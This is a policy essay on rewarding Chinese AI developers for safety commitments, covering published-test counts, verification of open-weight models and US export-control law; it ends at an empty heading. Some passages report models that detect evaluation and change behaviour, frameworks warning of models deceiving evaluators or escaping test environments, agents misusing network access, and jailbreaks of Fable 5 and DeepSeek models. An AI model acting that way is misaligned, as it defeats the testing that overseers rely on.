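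Roytburg gives an example of how Beijing might benefit. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as an attack on American chip controls. If many countries shared Pakistan's view, Washington might find it harder to persuade other governments to enforce the controls. But the controls are American law, which a speech at the UN does not change. Western recognition of Beijing would also add only a little to the support it has already gathered elsewhere.

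There is better evidence that talks bring the Chinese government prestige. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). During the visit, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Roytburg observes that this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

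It is much less clear how prestige would lead to better models. Prestige might help China recruit partners or researchers, but none of these accounts traces such an effect. A critic may still object to giving an authoritarian government more standing, but that objection is political and does not depend on the American lead.

### A developer that signs and publishes nothing

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer promises to publish its safety tests. A Western minister praises it at a summit, and its name appears on an official list. It then releases two models without publishing test results for either.

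The developer has gained very little capability. The praise may have brought it a few customers, and its government can cite the signature in a speech. The main damage is to safety, because customers may assume that somebody has tested the models, and other developers learn that they can get the same praise just by signing.

The developer's incentive to publish depends on when it receives recognition. Suppose recognition is worth 3 units to the developer, and testing and publishing reduce its gain by 2. If it receives all the recognition when it signs, it gains 3 units by publishing nothing and 1 by keeping its promise. If the minister instead gives half a unit for the signature and the other 2.5 after publication, the developer gains 0.5 by publishing nothing and 1 by keeping its promise, so it has a reason to publish.

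Governments could apply this by keeping a public register of whether developers have published the tests they promised for each release. By Concordia AI's count, only about half of China's leading developers publish safety results, so the register would distinguish between them. It would have to apply the same standard to Western companies, or Chinese developers would have good reason to dismiss it.

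## The argument that safety norms matter most where the lead is contested

A promise from a Chinese developer is worth paying for, whether in praise or in chips, only if keeping it would make people elsewhere safer. Supporters of inducements think it would, and that the promise matters more because Chinese developers are so close behind American ones. Their argument has five premises:

1. Severe AI accidents and misuse cross borders.
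2. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier for their conduct to matter.
3. A safety norm that binds only the leader is unstable, because the leader can point to its rivals' freedom as a reason to drop it.
4. Commitments change what developers do.
5. Inducements change whether developers commit.

Someone can believe that Chinese safety practices matter a lot and still oppose inducements. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wants both countries to make AI safer and to talk about how they do it, but would walk away from talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety for looser chip controls. An advocate of inducements also has to defend premises 4 and 5.

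### Harm that crosses borders

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that neither the United States nor China benefits from an unchecked race, because engineered pathogens and autonomous attacks on infrastructure would endanger both countries wherever they began. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology policy institute, made a similar case in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He thinks the two countries can do joint research, report incidents to each other and test each other's models by attacking them, even if their laws differ.

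The evidence is strongest for hacking. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), which over 100 experts helped write, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. Accidents have also crossed borders. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, Australia said in September 2026 that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached a government health portal.

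The evidence is less direct for biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the models would have helped. If a model did help someone start an epidemic, the disease would be very hard to keep inside one country.

*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) describes a danger particular to rivals. As AI systems act more on their own, a government may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital, officials in Washington might have to decide within hours whether China had attacked them. They would have much less reason to believe the company's explanation than Australia would have to believe an American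 company's.

The premise therefore holds well for the severe risks that safety commitments address, but not for everything people call AI safety. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice, for example, mostly harms its users, and their own government can deal with that.

### Whether Chinese developers' conduct matters

The conduct of a Chinese company about six months behind the frontier matters mainly because of open weights. Such a company mostly releases abilities that American models already have, but an American company can restrict a dangerous model to a few trusted customers. Once a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities, anyone can use them and nobody can take them back.

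Suppose that in April a closed American model becomes able to take over a typical company's network, and its developer gives it only to people who repair software. If Chinese models are six months behind, one could do the same in about October, so defenders have until then to fix what they can. Whether attackers get the ability that month depends on whether the Chinese developer tests for it and what it does with the result. A longer American lead would give defenders more time, but a Chinese developer would still face the same decision once its model caught up.

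Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect China to become competitive in AI whatever Washington does. They argue that China has plenty of skilled engineers and lacks only computing power, and that export controls can delay its access to that power but not block it forever. They also expect each tenfold increase in computing power to bring a smaller improvement than the last, so the leader cannot count on widening its lead.

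Chinese and American developers also make the vast majority of models that could power an agent that can hack on its own, according to The Indian Express. A safety norm would cover most of the danger if both groups followed it, but it would miss every Chinese open-weight model if only the Americans did.

Some Chinese developers have started to act on these risks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of the dangers that most worry specialists: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

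### A norm that binds only the leader

A developer that limits itself while its rival does not may fall behind, and then face pressure to drop the limit. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its earlier speed, while the rival continues at that earlier speed. After *t* months:

Lead = *L* − (1 − *r*)*t*

A leader that is six months ahead loses its lead after 24 months if it slows by a quarter (*r* = 0.75). If the rival slows by a quarter too, it never catches up.

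A promise to test shortens the lead much less than a promise to slow down. If the leader spends an extra month testing each model before release but keeps training the next one in the meantime, every release comes a month later. The lead drops from six months to five and stays there. The third premise is therefore much stronger for a promise to slow down than for a promise to test and publish.

American politicians and AI companies argued about the harder kind of promise in September 2026. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told CBS News that "if we just pause all development, they will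 race ahead" (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). As the premise predicts, Trump and Sacks both used China's freedom to continue as a reason for Americans not to limit themselves.

Sacks did accept voluntary restraint. In a post on X quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told the two companies to "go ahead" and slow down if they believed their models were that dangerous. He objected to making new regulation a condition of slowing down, and thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement. He also said that caution was good business, because the companies could face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack and because customers want models that behave predictably. If he is right, American developers have some reason to be careful even when Chinese developers are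 not.

It's also doubtful that a Chinese promise would change much in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to China to 2017 and says that the race narrative now crowds out useful policy. If companies and politicians use China partly as a convenient argument against rules, they may find another argument once Chinese developers sign a commitment. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke suspects that the American labs feel the most pressure from one another, and a Chinese safety commitment would not reduce that pressure.

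Beijing rejected the slowdown as well. Its foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing of China as a threat and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. Amodei's essay also calls for blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. A Chinese official who reads those proposals together will naturally ask whether the purpose is safety or keeping China behind.

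Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. NIPP, a defence policy institute, describes China's "net advantage" as slowing everyone else down while China speeds up. In a close race, each side has more to gain from a common norm, but also more reason to think that the other is using the norm to get ahead. Supporters want promises from Chinese developers because the race is close, but the same rivalry makes those promises harder to obtain.

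### Whether commitments change what developers do

The best evidence on Chinese practice comes from two counts of published safety tests. In its yearly *State of AI Safety in China* report, released in July 2026, Concordia AI counted how many leading developers had published safety results with at least one model over the previous year. SemiAnalysis looked at individual releases by nine companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

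| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Developers that published safety results with any release in a year | 5 of 10 |
| SemiAnalysis | Releases with a published safety result for that model | 31 of 857 (3.6%) |
| SemiAnalysis | Releases with such a result at or before launch | 9 of 857 (1.1%) |

Both results can be right. If a company publishes tests for one model and releases 49 others without any, Concordia AI counts it as a company that publishes, while SemiAnalysis finds results for 2% of its releases. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and accepted only a number or a substantial finding about a named model. They ignored general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe, and did not credit smaller versions of a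 model with the main version's results, which lowers the percentage for companies that release many sizes.

SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by these percentages and notes that a company may test a model without publishing anything. For an outsider, the last number in the table is probably more worrying. Of the 31 models with published results, 22 had none until after launch, by which time anyone can download an open-weight model.

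Nobody seems to have made the same count for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish long safety reports with some of their major models, but American practice is uneven too. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index, says that most frontier labs publish no comparable results for safety, fairness or security, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks the index tracks.

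The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies more broadly, using a panel of experts to grade nine of them in six areas. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe all received failing grades. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul safety commitments and DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry's version, so signing is not enough to make a company careful.

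To find out whether signing helps, researchers would have to compare what companies published before and after they signed, and then compare those results with companies that never signed. SemiAnalysis recorded a date for each release, so its data could support such a study. Its headline figure doesn't show whether signing helps because it combines years before and after the Chinese commitments.

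Other changes in China are hard to attribute to commitments. According to Concordia AI, the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. ByteDance also set up a safety department. Government priorities, commercial worries or alarm at what the newest models can do could have led to either change.

Laws probably affect developers' behavior more than promises do, but China's rules leave a gap. Companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China have to register it, and some must pass a security assessment before launch. Zhao points out that publishing weights alone may not count as offering a service. SemiAnalysis adds that no binding rule requires developers to assess risks when a model becomes especially capable. A voluntary promise to test powerful open-weight models before release would fill that gap,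 if companies kept it.

Strict rules also don't guarantee good safeguards. In December 2025 the China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* described how DeepSeek and Alibaba models gave dangerous instructions in response to a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. China's regulators had concentrated for years on a different problem, what models say about politics.

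### What outsiders can verify

Sacks's best-known objection to an agreement with China is that Americans can neither trust nor verify its promises. In NIPP's more technical version, arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy, so inspectors have no obvious thing to count.

Both objections are strong against a promise to slow down. How well they work against other promises depends on what a company leaves in public view:

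| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety results with each release | Whether results appeared, and when | Results the company left out |
| Train models to refuse dangerous requests | How often a published model refuses | How unpublished models behave |
| Release nothing above a danger threshold | Whether testers can get the dangerous ability out of the published weights | Abilities that nobody managed to get out |
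| Report serious incidents | Incidents that the company or a victim announces | Incidents that only the authorities hear about |
| Slow down training | Very little | Most of what happens in the data centre |

Published weights make a real difference here. Suppose a developer says its model refuses 95% of a public list of 400 malicious requests. A tester can download the weights, run the same requests and count. If the model refuses only 280 of them, or 70%, the tester can work out how much of the difference might be chance:

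2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.046

Chance could plausibly account for about 4.6 of the 25 percentage points in the gap. The developer may have used different settings, so it should publish those too. If the tester uses the same settings and still gets 70%, the claim was wrong.

A test of this kind needs no inspectors and no permission from Beijing. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek's models, and Concordia AI evaluates models independently through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A Chinese open-weight developer is easier to check this way than an American company with a closed model, because the American company decides who may test its model and how.

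The International AI Safety Report says that some models can now detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so a model may have a dangerous ability that testers fail to find. Testers should try both the developer's website and the downloaded model, because a company can protect its site with filters that are not part of the weights, and the model may behave much worse without them.

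Incidents inside a company are much harder to learn about. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that American rules don't require public disclosure either. Z.ai posted a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Chinese technical papers describe agents that misused network access or crashed a company's own systems, but none that Colville read reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

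Listed companies disclose a little more. Z.ai and MiniMax had to describe their business to investors when they went public, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these filings as a new way to see how the two companies talk about safety. However, statements to investors about company policies can't replace test results.

Verifying a slowdown would require a new system. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power, modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests during the Cold War. Until governments build such a system, Sacks's objection still applies to any promise about the speed of training.

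### Whether China wants what is on offer

Even if a promise would be useful and checkable, Chinese developers may not be willing to make it in exchange for Western inducements. Several events in 2026 suggest that Chinese companies and officials want something other than what Americans tend to offer, or prefer to act on their own.

*Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that several leading Chinese technology companies would not meet the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, when it visited in July, its first such visit in seven years. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point". The refusal is weak evidence about inducements, because the commission writes about China's military and economic power, had nothing obvious to offer the companies, and arrived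 just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. But if companies are that wary of a meeting, they will probably be even warier of letting foreign evaluators into their laboratories.

On 14 September a Chinese standards committee issued version 3.0 of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). The framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. For AI agents, it recommends giving each one its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve risky actions.

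No Western government paid for this framework, and it covers many of the dangers that American researchers worry about. It came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, so a wish to look responsible may have influenced the timing. But Beijing is unlikely to have written a detailed document for its own industry mainly to impress foreigners. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out that the framework also classes supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk. American officials regard those controls as protection, so the two governments disagree about whether a chip licence would be a reward or the removal of a wrong.

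**Draft export controls.** In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on AI technology. As ChinaTalk (2026) explains, a company would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code or unpublished training methods of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

- more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, about five times what the largest Chinese models had used by then
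- more than two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceeded, including Kimi K3
- a place among the world's top ten in a major ranking

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights, and Concordia AI judged in its newsletter that the draft would not end open-weight releases. While taking comments on the draft, the ministry required companies to register such exports in advance.

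If the final rules resemble the draft, a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission to give Britain's AISI an unreleased model to test. An inducement that persuades the company would then not be enough. Stricter licensing could also leave outsiders with fewer published weights to test.

Beijing seems to want mainly international standing. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing's aim as an equal seat where countries set AI standards. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should play the main role and that "no single country or enterprise" could solve these problems alone (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

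Recognition may already have persuaded Beijing once, without a large concession. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first rebuffed proposals for safety talks, partly out of anger about export controls. He says it agreed after seeing that the world was looking to the two strongest countries for leadership and that talking had little downside. But Beijing agreed only to talk, and it may want much more in return for a promise that costs its companies money.

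One specific wish looks promising. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and chairs a new Chinese standards group, wants countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. AISI could, for example, agree to accept results from his laboratory if it published its methods and let AISI repeat a sample of the tests. Chinese developers would gain some credibility abroad and would not have to take the same test twice. They would gain almost no capability, and the condition would produce exactly the disclosures that are missing now. (Zhou has not proposed these terms.)

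### Inducements and the alternatives

An inducement makes sense only for a safety measure that a developer would not take anyway. Suppose a developer would lose 3 units and gain 2 by taking a measure, while people abroad would gain 4. The developer won't take the measure on its own, but it would for an offer worth slightly more than 1 unit. The offer is a good deal for the people abroad if they give up less than 4 units, including any lead they lose. If the developer itself gained 4 units from the measure, it would act without an offer, and any inducement would be wasted.

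Companies already have plenty of reasons to stop an agent from damaging their servers. They have less reason to spend weeks testing whether their published weights would help someone attack a foreign hospital, because most of the benefit goes to strangers. Inducements are most likely to be useful for measures that mainly benefit people outside the company.

Under Sheehan's alternative, safety in parallel, each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two exchange warnings and testing methods where that helps. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. He doesn't expect Americans to believe what Chinese officials tell them, but he thinks a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Knowing that could keep leaders from racing harder because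 they assume the worst.

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, makes a broadly similar argument in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He wants the two countries to discuss grave risks while they compete. Parallel action requires little from either country and doesn't depend on trust. Framework 3.0 is a fair example of what it can produce. The weakness of parallel action is that self-interest gives a developer little reason to protect people in another country, such as those in a foreign hospital. Sheehan says his own approach might be insufficient.

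Western laboratories can also publish their safety methods for anyone to use. This reaches developers who would never sign an agreement, and it avoids the argument about rewarding China. Brundage and Werner also suggest that the US government pay to repair flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect hospitals from hacking tools whether they are Chinese, American or home-made. But publication only makes safety cheaper. A company that doesn't want to test, or doesn't want to share the results, can ignore the methods even when they are free.

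Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that chip controls have failed and that Washington should seek a safety agreement, as it did with Moscow on nuclear weapons. Brundage and Werner think the controls slowed China down but also led its researchers to get more out of fewer chips. The Cairo Review warns that America's aggressive approach could disrupt progress towards a global safety framework.

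The present controls don't encourage safety commitments, because a threat or punishment changes what a company does only if the company can avoid it by behaving differently. Z.ai would stay on the Entity List even if it published every test it ran, and Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips doesn't depend on whether it checks Kimi for dangerous abilities. Washington could attach safety conditions to its sanctions, but promising to lift a sanction in return for published tests would itself be an inducement.

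## What US law lets companies give a Chinese developer

Suppose an American lab wants to help a Chinese developer test its models for dangerous abilities, on condition that the developer publishes the results. The lab must first check whether US export rules cover what it wants to give. If they do, it must check whether sending the item to China, or to this particular developer, requires a licence. Other laws apply if the lab wants to invest or to act with its competitors.

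These rules contain no exception for inducements. BIS, the bureau that runs US export controls, could consider a safety commitment when deciding on a licence application. But a lab that goes ahead without a required licence breaks the law, however good its reasons are. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, so lawyers tend to refuse anything doubtful.

### Is it subject to the EAR?

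The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The main concern for AI labs is technology, which the statute behind the EAR defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). An unpublished method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests could meet that definition.

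An item subject to the EAR doesn't necessarily need a licence. Most ordinary items fall into a catch-all category called EAR99, which companies can send to most Chinese customers without one. But companies need a licence to send even EAR99 items to some recipients.

Two exclusions place much safety research outside the EAR. The first, 15 CFR 734.7, covers published information. Information is published when a lab makes it available to the public without restricting who may pass it on, for example on an open website, in a library or at a conference that anyone interested can attend. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that the lab sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers in order to publish it. A lab that posts a testing protocol online can therefore send the same protocol to any Chinese company, but emailing an unpublished protocol to a single company doesn't count as publishing it.

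The same exclusion applies to software, so an American developer generally needs no licence to publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

The second exclusion, 15 CFR 734.8, covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that studies how to detect deception in language models would normally qualify. A company's safety team may qualify too, but its case is weaker if managers decide after each project whether to release the results, as they do at Anthropic.

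The exclusion for fundamental research covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. A lab may need a licence to give its partners controlled source code, even if the partners will publish their findings.

BIS changed several other parts of the EAR in November 2026. The law firms that summarised those changes list none to either exclusion.

Under 15 CFR 734.13, a company exports an item when it ships or transmits it out of the United States. It can also export technology or source code by releasing it to a foreign person through speech, writing or letting the person inspect something that reveals it. If the release happens inside the United States, BIS treats it as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

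If an engineer from Beijing visits a lab in San Francisco and reads unpublished source code on a colleague's screen, US law treats the lab as having exported the code to China. This doesn't apply if the engineer has a green card, because US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

### Is it controlled?

BIS lists the items it considers sensitive on the Commerce Control List and gives each type an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Each entry shows which countries an item needs a licence to be exported to. A lab has to check the entries for chips, some encryption software and certain chipmaking technology, among other things.

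For a while the list also had an entry for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added ECCN 4E091, which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control applied to those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in China's draft export controls.

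An H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 of them and got 40% of their top speed, it would reach the threshold after about 290 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

A developer with such a model would have needed a licence to send the weights anywhere abroad. BIS said it would presume approval for 18 destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for all others. A companion rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-designed chips.

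BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, shortly before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed ECCN 4E091 and the companion rule on foreign models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

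As a result, the control list had no entry specifically for AI model weights in December 2026. This is surprising, given how much the US government worries about Chinese companies copying American models through ordinary accounts. Other entries might still cover a particular model, such as one specially designed to produce hacking tools. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and in June 2026 it showed how far it was willing to take this power.

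### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government uses such letters to notify a company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export without one. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

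The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not separate users by nationality at such short notice. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials, who feared that attackers would use the method. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months.

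The order also created a legal risk for companies that had built the models into their own products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company could violate such an order even if no one logs in to Claude. If its internal software automatically forwards requests to a controlled model, a foreign employee who uses that software is using the model.

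In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", as well as their and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5 in the letter. The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that the order had a firm legal basis. Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Before June 2026, nobody had used these provisions to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

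The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's position was that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use software on its American servers, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

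Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the restrictions ended so soon, the court may never decide whether they were lawful. Lawyers could read the order narrowly, as a response to two models that were unusually good at hacking, or broadly, as a claim of authority to control access to any AI model.

### Who receives it?

BIS puts an organisation on the Entity List when it has reason to believe the organisation has acted, or may act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. It listed Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, for allegedly developing large AI models and chips for defence. A year earlier, the academy had hosted a meeting at which Chinese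 and Western scientists drew up red lines for AI.

Zhipu's Entity List entry requires a licence for all items subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A lab could privately share an unpublished testing method classified as EAR99 with most Chinese companies without a licence, but it would need one to share the same method with Zhipu, even though Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

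The listing still allows an American researcher to send Zhipu a published paper, speak to its staff at an open conference or write a paper with them for publication. Since 2022, BIS has also let companies share some low-level technology with listed firms while they write technical standards together. Labs could use this to develop common testing standards with Zhipu, as long as the discussion doesn't turn into private help with Zhipu's own models.

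DeepSeek's position is less certain. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government had approved DeepSeek for listing but held the decision back. The restrictions apply only once BIS publishes a company's listing, so until then a lab can treat DeepSeek like any other unlisted Chinese developer. But a year-long project could become illegal halfway through, and a cautious lab would probably avoid sending anything it might later have to explain.

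**Subsidiaries.** In September 2025 BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the export restrictions on listed organisations to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. Their shares are added together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a start-up and another owned 25%, the start-up would face the restrictions. Six weeks later, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule applies again, and a lab has to check its Chinese partner's owners, as well as the partner itself, against the lists.

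An unlisted recipient can still be off limits because of what it does. Under 15 CFR 744.22, a lab needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to a Chinese military intelligence organisation. 15 CFR 744.6 also restricts what Americans may do to support such organisations, even when they send nothing. An American who advises a Chinese company on testing therefore has to stop if she learns the work is for military intelligence.

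### Computing power in data centres abroad

Instead of advice, a lab might offer a Chinese developer computing power for safety tests. Until November 2026 the law on this was loose. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips without a licence, but they could rent them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

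On 16 November BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50). As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication three days later, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its main provision, a new section of the EAR (15 CFR 744.24), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The section treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It applies in the same way to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

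The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips to which these companies have access. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

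A data centre can let Chinese companies use 757 H200s before its suppliers need a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates the equivalent for newer chips, such as 334 of Nvidia's B200s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 chips could repeat in roughly five months. The same chips would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

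A small offer would fit under this limit. If a lab lent a Chinese developer 64 H200s for safety tests, it would use about 8% of the limit, although the data centre would also have to count whatever its other Chinese customers were using. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.

Under the rule, a chip seller is expected to obtain its data-centre customer's own checks on who the centre's users are and who owns or controls those users. If the centre won't provide this information or doesn't have it, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before going ahead.

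The rule also covers some indirect help. BIS says in the rule's introduction that a licence may be needed when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If an American lab runs Claude or GPT on rented servers in Ireland and gives Moonshot access for safety tests, the owner of those servers may have to count some of that computing power towards the limit, though it is unclear how much.

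One exception lets a data centre provide computing power for a system that only ranks or recommends products and content, such as the one that chooses videos for a social media user, if the supplier reports this to BIS. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content, such as language models.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), centres already providing more than the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mostly to stop smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also mentions a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

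BIS claims that some chip rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal under an older rule. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. It wants companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. National Law Review's lawyers mock this position because BIS had appeared to tolerate such rentals for years.

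Both provisions apply to chips that leave the United States, so the new rule doesn't by its terms restrict a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia. A lab that wants to lend chips for safety tests would face fewer licence requirements in the United States than in Malaysia, and it could monitor the work more easily. It would still have to consider the risk of an "is informed" letter and the reaction in Congress.

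BIS may not have the authority for the whole rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the pending bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A data centre operator could challenge the rule in court, but companies have to comply unless a judge suspends it.

### Companies in allied countries

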